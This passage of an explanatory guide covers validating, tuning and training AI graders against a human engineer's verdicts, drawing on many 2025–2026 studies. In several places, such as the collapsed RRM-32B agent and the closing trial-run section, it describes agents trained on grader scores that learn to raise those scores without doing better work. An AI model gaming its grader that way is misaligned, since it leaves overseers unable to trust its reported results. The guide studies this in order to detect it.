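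One experiment gives modest evidence that advice closer to a human's also works better. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a grader, one rewarded only for correct verdicts and the other also for matching human criticisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro then edited answers using each grader's criticisms, with instructions to change nothing else. The second version's criticisms led to better results on maths (68.4% against 67.0%), coding (87.2% against 82.3%) and open-ended questions (7.0% against 6.6%). The coding gap is about eight problems out of 164. However, Gemini was a much stronger model than the one that wrote the answers.

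### What the adviser needs to know

An adviser's knowledge of the task may matter more than how well it writes criticism. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave the same small agent, Llama 3 8B, several kinds of help with online shopping, simple science experiments and a crafting game. The environments themselves scored the results.

| Source of the criticism | Average score |
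|---|---|
| None | 12.7 |
| The agent itself | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 |
| An 8B model trained to criticise | 61.4 |

The agent did worse with its own criticism than with none, and its shopping score fell from 13.5 to 1.5. So stopping to reconsider doesn't fully explain the gains from the other advisers. The trained adviser was much smaller than GPT-4o, but it had learned from criticisms that GPT-4 wrote with access to an expert's solution. Yang and colleagues also kept only criticisms from attempts that succeeded.

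Advice can also be used to train the agent. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt customer-service and shopping tasks. Gemma 4 31B then reviewed every step and, for each mistake, wrote a criticism and the action the agent should have taken. The researchers left the mistake in the record and trained the agent to write the criticism followed by the correct action. The agents had no reviewer during the final tests.

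Agents trained this way had a success rate 8.4 percentage points higher than agents trained on the corrected actions alone, averaged over four agents and two sets of tasks. In a separate comparison, Zeng and colleagues left the mistakes in the record and trained the agents on either the criticisms or the corrections. Agents trained on the criticisms did better in all eight cases, by an average of 5 points, so explaining what was wrong evidently taught them something that the right action didn't.

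The reviewer had information the agents lacked, including the correct actions and the criteria for success. When the researchers removed this information, success on the customer-service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points across three agents. Replacing the reviewer's detailed instructions with a minimal prompt lowered success by less than 3 points. For a code grader, this suggests that a reference patch or a list of the engineer's past objections would improve its advice more than longer instructions on how to review code.

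### When the adviser also scores the revision

All of this requires someone other than the advising grader to judge whether the revision is better. If the grader that recommended adding comments also scores the next version, it will approve that version because it has comments. Its score then measures how well the agent followed the advice, which may not have improved the work.

Suppose the grader scores the same 300 revisions that the engineer judged:

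| Advice the agent received | Engineer accepts | Grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| The grader's | 45 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| The engineer's | 75 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The grader's advice is much better than the engineer's according to the grader's scores, but much worse according to the engineer's verdicts. The engineer rejected at least 45 of the 90 revisions that the grader accepted after its own advice. A team that stops revising when the grader accepts a revision, and reports how often that happens, will report all 90, including those the engineer rejected.

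Using a different model to score the revisions removes only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues did this, but the scorer used the same rubric that the adviser had used to choose its hints. If a rubric gives points for comments and doesn't mention hidden failures, the adviser will steer the agent towards comments and the scorer will reward them.

In the customer-service tasks that Zeng and colleagues used, Gemma 4 31B reviewed the agents' steps, played the customer and judged part of the outcome. That could have favoured agents trained on its criticisms. But in the shopping tasks, a fixed check determined whether the agent had bought the right item, and the average gain over corrected actions was larger (10.7 points, compared with 6.0 in the customer-service tasks), so Gemma's several roles don't explain the benefit.

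Fixed checks like this one, or the known answers to the maths problems in JETTS, don't depend on the adviser, but they cover only what someone thought to check. The payment patch passed its tests from the start. For work like that, the engineer has to judge at least a sample of the revisions without knowing which advice the agent received or how the grader rated the result.

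## Revising the grader and training an agent on it

Validation gives the team a list of cases on which the grader and the engineer disagree, such as the 30 in the example with 200 patches. The engineer was probably wrong about some of them. If the team edits the grader's prompt until all 30 disagreements disappear, agreement will go up but the grader will get worse, because it will repeat the engineer's mistakes.

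### Sorting the disagreements

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grader error | The engineer judges the patch again, without seeing either verdict, and still disagrees with the grader | Change the prompt, the rubric or the model |
| Human error | The engineer withdraws the verdict after noticing something | Correct the reference and look for the same mistake elsewhere |
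| Unclear rubric | Two engineers read the same rule differently, and agree once someone spells it out | Add the missing rule, then have the engineers and the grader judge the affected cases again |
| Legitimate difference | The engineers understand each other's reasons and still disagree | Keep both verdicts, and don't tune the grader towards either unless someone with authority picks one |

A quick first check is whether people agree with each other on the case. In the more reliable studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* examined, models agreed with a person about 89% of the time on texts two other people had labelled the same way, and 66% of the time on texts those two had labelled differently. If three engineers reject a patch and the grader accepts it, the grader is probably wrong, but if the engineers split, you can learn little about the grader from the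 mismatch.

Whoever reviews the mismatches shouldn't know which verdict came from the grader. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two models look for unsupported claims in summaries. Two people then reviewed cases where a model disagreed with the dataset's human label. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on another. This suggests that many of the labels were wrong, but the reviewers had read the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them, as GPT-4's suggestions persuaded the crowd workers described earlier.

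*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a better procedure to compare two graders, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. People reviewed the cases where at least one grader disagreed with the original label, along with a sample where both agreed with it. The reviewers didn't see the original labels. On one benchmark, they sided with GPT-6 Astra in 57 of the 69 cases where the graders differed, and with JEV in one. So most of the gap between the graders came from JEV's errors rather than bad labels.

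The sample of agreed cases matters because a review of mismatches alone can only raise the agreement figure. Suppose the engineer was wrong in 5 of the 30 mismatches. Correcting those labels raises agreement from 85% to 87.5%. The team then rechecks 34 of the 170 matching cases and finds 2 in which the engineer and the grader made the same mistake. That suggests about 10 shared mistakes among the 170, and correcting them all would lower agreement to 82.5%, below the original 85%. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) checked 100 cases on which two model graders had agreed and overturned 10 of the verdicts.

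It also helps to look for patterns in the disagreements before fixing anything. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a grader and a human disagreed on 102 of 521 details in bibliographic references, and two patterns accounted for 66 of the disagreements: references filed under the wrong type of publication, and references that gave a preprint's identifier instead of the published version's. Adding two sentences to the rubric might settle most of these 66. The patterns can differ between graders. A linguist who sorted the errors of two graders for *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, found that one often marked correct answers as incomplete, while the other more often treated two answers with the same meaning as different.

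When a grader and a person disagree, it is easy to blame the grader for an unclear rubric. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measured whether models hold their position when a user pushes back. On 30 shared items, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the grader and a person, and most disagreements concerned partial capitulation. The paper concludes that the main problem is the boundary between labels. That is plausible, but two careless people and a careless grader could produce the same numbers. A better test is to define partial capitulation in writing and then check whether the two people agree more.

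Disagreements that look like differences of opinion can also come from missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in OpenAI's medical benchmark. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing facts should help only a little, though, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained about 3% of the variation. Differences in the doctors' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. A team should therefore ask reviewers why they disagree on a case before deciding that they hold different standards.

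### Tuning on the same cases

Suppose the grader and the engineer disagree on 20 of 100 practice patches, and the team adds a sentence to the rubric for each one. A rule that a log nobody reads doesn't count as reporting a failure will help with future patches. A rule that changes to the invoice importer need two tests settles one case and may never apply again. After 20 such edits, the grader could match the engineer on all 100 practice patches. But if only a quarter of the edits apply generally, agreement on new patches might rise only from 80% to 85%. The gap between agreement on practice patches and on new ones grows further if the team tries many versions of the rubric and keeps one that scored best by luck, as described earlier.

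*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) used model graders to score how faithfully a sentence reported the data behind it. The researchers repeatedly revised the graders' prompt on 540 sentences they had scored by hand, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the grader. They then tried the final prompt on 108 held-out sentences.

| Grader | Kappa on the 540 tuning cases | Kappa on the 108 held-out cases |
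|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

The other graders did about as well on the held-out cases as before, so those cases weren't simply harder. More likely, the prompt had come to fit DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the tuning cases. Using DeepSeek anyway would have distorted the study's main result. The researchers wanted to know whether models report data less faithfully when the data are false, and that effect was 0.177 points on a five-point scale by DeepSeek's scores but 0.049 by Kimi K3's.

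A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of agreement on new work of the same kind until the team edits the prompt to fix mismatches found in it. After that, the held-out cases have become practice cases too. A team with 300 reserved cases can split them into three batches and open one for each major revision. With 100 cases, a result of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points from a new prompt may be due to chance.

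### Which rubric changes help

Yamauchi and colleagues removed parts of a complete grading prompt to see which ones mattered. Without the descriptions of what each score means, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell from 0.666 to 0.591. Without the reference answer, it fell to 0.638. The correlation for Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker grader, fell more in both cases. Describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five, so a rubric's author can concentrate on describing very good and very bad work clearly. Averaging five scores from GPT-4o gave a correlation of 0.666, compared with 0.635 for its single most likely answer.

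The same rubric edit can raise one grader's agreement with people and lower another's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that adding examples, adding context and grading each criterion in a separate call tended to raise agreement, while complicated rubrics tended to lower it. But when they added context and three scored examples to a rubric for school essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Both models are old, but the result is a good reason to test an edit on the grader that will use it.

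Rubric edits that make graders agree with one another can also mislead teams. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the same rubrics and found the clauses they disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human verdicts. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Rewriting the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, did little to raise agreement among the graders. On two other datasets, the targeted edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

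This makes sense if the model rewriting the rubric has to guess what the human wants. Suppose graders disagree about whether a log that nobody opens counts as reporting a failure, and the model rewrites the rubric to accept any log. The graders will then agree with each other but not with the engineer. Looking at where graders disagree is an easy way to find the unclear rule, but the engineer has to decide what the rule should be.

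### Critique first or verdict first

Many prompts tell the grader to write a critique before its verdict, in the hope of making the verdict more careful. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues, whose revision experiment appeared in the previous section, tested three versions of the grader in the same study: critique first, verdict first, and verdict only. They used each version to train two small agents on medical and scientific questions, then compared the agents on four test sets.

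When the weaker grader, Qwen2.5 3B, gave its verdict first, it produced the best agent in all eight comparisons, counting one tie. For the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, this order was best in only four of eight, again counting one tie. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict that matches it. Many of the differences were tiny, so the results for GPT-OSS-20B are best read as showing no clear advantage for one order over another.

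Yamauchi and colleagues found that having the grader reason before scoring helped only when the rubric was poor. When the prompt contained score descriptions and a reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without it. When the prompt contained neither, the correlation was 0.487 with reasoning and 0.422 without it.

Long reasoning by a model trained to do it is different from a short critique. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 graders with thinking mode on and off. For the 4B model, thinking raised average accuracy from 79% to 90%, with the largest gains on maths and code (77% to 96%) and on difficult conversations (60% to 79%). On safety questions, a detailed rubric without thinking did better than thinking without a rubric (95% against 88%). A reasonable format to try is therefore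 thinking first, then the verdict, then the critique for the agent.

A critique that comes after the verdict can't have produced it, but the editing tests described earlier are necessary with either order.

Zhang and colleagues also compared grading one criterion per call with grading all the criteria in a single call. Combining them lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller grader became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part of the list. A team that has to combine criteria to save money should at least check whether moving a criterion within the list changes the verdict on it.

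### Training the grader to give the right reasons

A team with thousands of human verdicts can train the grader itself rather than only revise its prompt. The simplest method is to have the grader judge cases that people have already judged, with a reward of 1 for a matching verdict and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues, who built MetaJudge, trained Qwen3 graders this way on HelpSteer3 and found that the graders' reasons got worse. Rationale consistency, the share of people's reasons that the grader also gives, fell from 0.25 to 0.21. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total.

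This happens because the grader gets nearly the same reward whether or not it checks the work. Checking whether a patch reports damaged payments takes effort, and a superficial sign of quality, such as tidy structure, usually leads to the same verdict, so nothing in training preserves the checking. Lai and colleagues saw a similar effect. On HelpSteer3, training Qwen3-14B only on verdicts raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts that miss the decisive reasons, rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Spurious correctness also rose by about nine points on each of the two other benchmarks. The smaller Qwen3-8B changed much less. Its spurious correctness rose by 1.3 and 2.2 points on those two benchmarks and fell by 1.2 points on HelpSteer3.

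Wang and colleagues' remedy was to multiply two rewards:

final reward = rationale reward × verdict reward

The verdict reward is still 1 or 0, so a wrong verdict earns nothing however good the reasons are. The rationale reward is average precision, which depends on the order of the grader's reasons. For each of the grader's reasons that matches one of the human's, it calculates what fraction of the reasons up to and including that one match. It then adds these fractions and divides the total by the number of reasons the human gave.

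For the payment patch, the engineer gave four reasons and the grader gave five. Only the grader's second and third reasons matched any of the engineer's, so 1 of its first 2 reasons matched, and 2 of its first 3. The reward is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.29. If the grader had put the two matching reasons first, the reward would have been (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5. Rationale consistency is 0.5 in both cases, so rewarding it would not train the grader to move the complaint about missing comments down from the top of the list. The order matters when an agent can fix only a few things before it resubmits.

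The measure has two weaknesses. It doesn't penalize useless reasons at the end of the list, since they come after the last match. It also treats all of the engineer's reasons as equally important, so the grader gets the same score whether it lists the missing test first or the vanishing payments first.

Training with the combined reward raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. Verdicts also improved. The 14B grader averaged 82.9% accuracy on two benchmarks outside the training data, compared with 76.8% after training on verdicts alone. But on creative writing judged by different annotators, rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The grader had apparently learned mostly what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to say, so a team that wants a grader to give its own engineer's reasons will probably need to train it on those reasons.

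Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the grader only for its rationale, and it began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasons. When the reward doesn't depend on the verdict, a grader could list all the engineer's objections to the payment patch and still accept it.

Lai and colleagues applied the same idea more strictly, giving a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and the rationale includes the decisive reasons. This reduced the 14B grader's spurious correctness to 29.2% and raised its accuracy to 76.3%. But the reference rationales came from Gemini 3 Pro, so the grader learned to give reasons that match Gemini's, which may differ from a person's.

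### Training an agent on the grader's verdicts

Lai and colleagues also tested how much a grader's reasons matter in training. They used two graders with almost the same accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train separate copies of the same agent, Qwen3-8B.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Verdict accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
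| Verdict accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Effect on the agent | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The agent trained with RRM-32B got much worse on average across general conversation, science, code and instruction following. Its reward rose steadily throughout training, so a team watching only the grader's scores would have thought the training was going well.

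The two graders also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't show that bad reasons caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues therefore compared seven graders. The average performance of the agents trained on these graders correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the graders' verdict accuracy, depending on the benchmark, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of cases where the verdict and the reasons were both right.

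That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published HelpSteer3 figures for the other six graders are about 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.90 for verdict and reasons together. The combined measure still predicts the outcome better, but with six graders the difference could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that verdict accuracy usually works as a guide but can fail badly, and that checking the reasons would have given a warning in the case where it failed.

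Training the grader on reasons also produced better agents. The untrained agent averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks. Training it with the original Qwen3-14B as grader raised the average to 59.1. With a grader trained only on verdicts, the average was 59.4, and with one trained on verdicts and reasons, it was 61.7. For the 8B grader, the agent trained with the verdict-only version scored slightly lower than the agent trained with the original (57.6 against 58.1).

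Wang and colleagues found a larger gain in creative writing. An agent trained with their combined-reward grader scored 69.1% on that part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only grader. They suggest that writing prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a grader can easily ignore while still picking the better story most of the time. On the benchmark's difficult general prompts, the gain was 2 points, which is within the margin of error. A model grader also scores Arena-Hard, so these results don't show that people would prefer the higher-scoring agent's stories.

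### When better judgments did not train better agents

The September 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues seems to conflict with this, because the more accurate way of grading didn't always produce the better agent. The clearest example is its comparison of true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings tested, yet they produced the better agent in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller grader, ratings produced the better agent in only three of eight.

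The reason is probably how the training method, GRPO, uses rewards. The agent writes eight answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight get the same reward, the agent learns nothing from them. For example, if one of eight attempts at the payment job reports most of the damaged records but none reports them all, a true-or-false grader correctly fails all eight. If a grader instead gives the best attempt a 4 and the other seven a 1, training makes answers like the best one more likely, even if the engineer would have scored them differently. Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight settings.

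The study measured graders' accuracy against a majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and no person judged the cases. A "less accurate" grader therefore disagreed more often with the majority of these three larger models, and it might sometimes be closer to a human evaluator. GPT-OSS-120B also scored the trained agents. The agents in the main comparisons had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the one additional agent had about 7 billion, so the results may not hold for much larger agents.

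The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Both show that a grader's verdict accuracy can be a poor predictor of the quality of the agent trained on it. Lai and colleagues point to the grader's reasons, while Zhang and colleagues point to whether its scores distinguish between similar answers. A grader could easily have one strength without the other. Zhang and colleagues checked critiques only for whether each one supported the grader's own verdict. A critique that rejects the payment patch for its missing comments passes that check, even though the engineer would call the critique wrong. So their study can't show whether graders whose reasons are closer to a human's train better agents.

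Neither group asked people to judge the trained agents' work, so the question that matters most to the engineer, whether training produces more work they would accept, remains open. A team can answer it for its own case with a short trial run. It trains the agent for a while, then has the engineer judge 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after, mixed in random order. If the grader's scores have risen but the engineer's acceptance rate hasn't, the agent is learning to score higher without getting better by the engineer's standards. The team should then stop training and look at which outputs the grader now overrates.

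### When to validate again

A new agent needs new human verdicts because a grader's error rate depends on which model produced the work. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a grader disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of texts overall but on 28.9% of those written by OPT, an older model. The two graders in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) were lenient towards the best models, and both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. An agent just trained on the grader's scores also counts as new, and is probably the riskiest kind, since training has rewarded whatever the grader overrates.

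A new version of the grader takes less work to check because the engineer's verdicts on the locked cases are still valid, so the team only has to run the new model on them. The old prompt may not suit the new model, though. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of tuning a grader's prompt on two models, and only two were among the best trade-offs between error and cost for both models.

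New tasks can undo earlier tuning even when the grader and the agent stay the same. Kleinkop and colleagues had graders score conversations with shopping chatbots from 1 to 5 and revised the prompts as human scores came in. After the 214th conversation, they changed the mix of good and bad conversations. Before the change, one method that kept rewriting the rubric had cut a small GPT-5.4 model's average error to 0.37 points, less than half the original prompt's error. Just after the change, its error was 0.66, about 12% higher than the original prompt's error at that point. Further revisions reduced it to 0.52. Revising whenever the average error over the last 20 conversations passed 0.4 worked better than revising on a fixed schedule.

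Those experiments had a human score for every conversation as soon as it ended. Few teams can manage that, so a small regular sample is more realistic. Suppose the grader normally disagrees with the engineer on 5% of patches, and the engineer judges 50 random patches each month without seeing the grader's verdicts. If the team investigates whenever it finds six or more mismatches, it will get a false alarm about once every 26 months, and it will have about a 78% chance of noticing a rise to 15% in the first month. As with the original reference, the engineer should also judge a few new patches deliberately written to hide failures.
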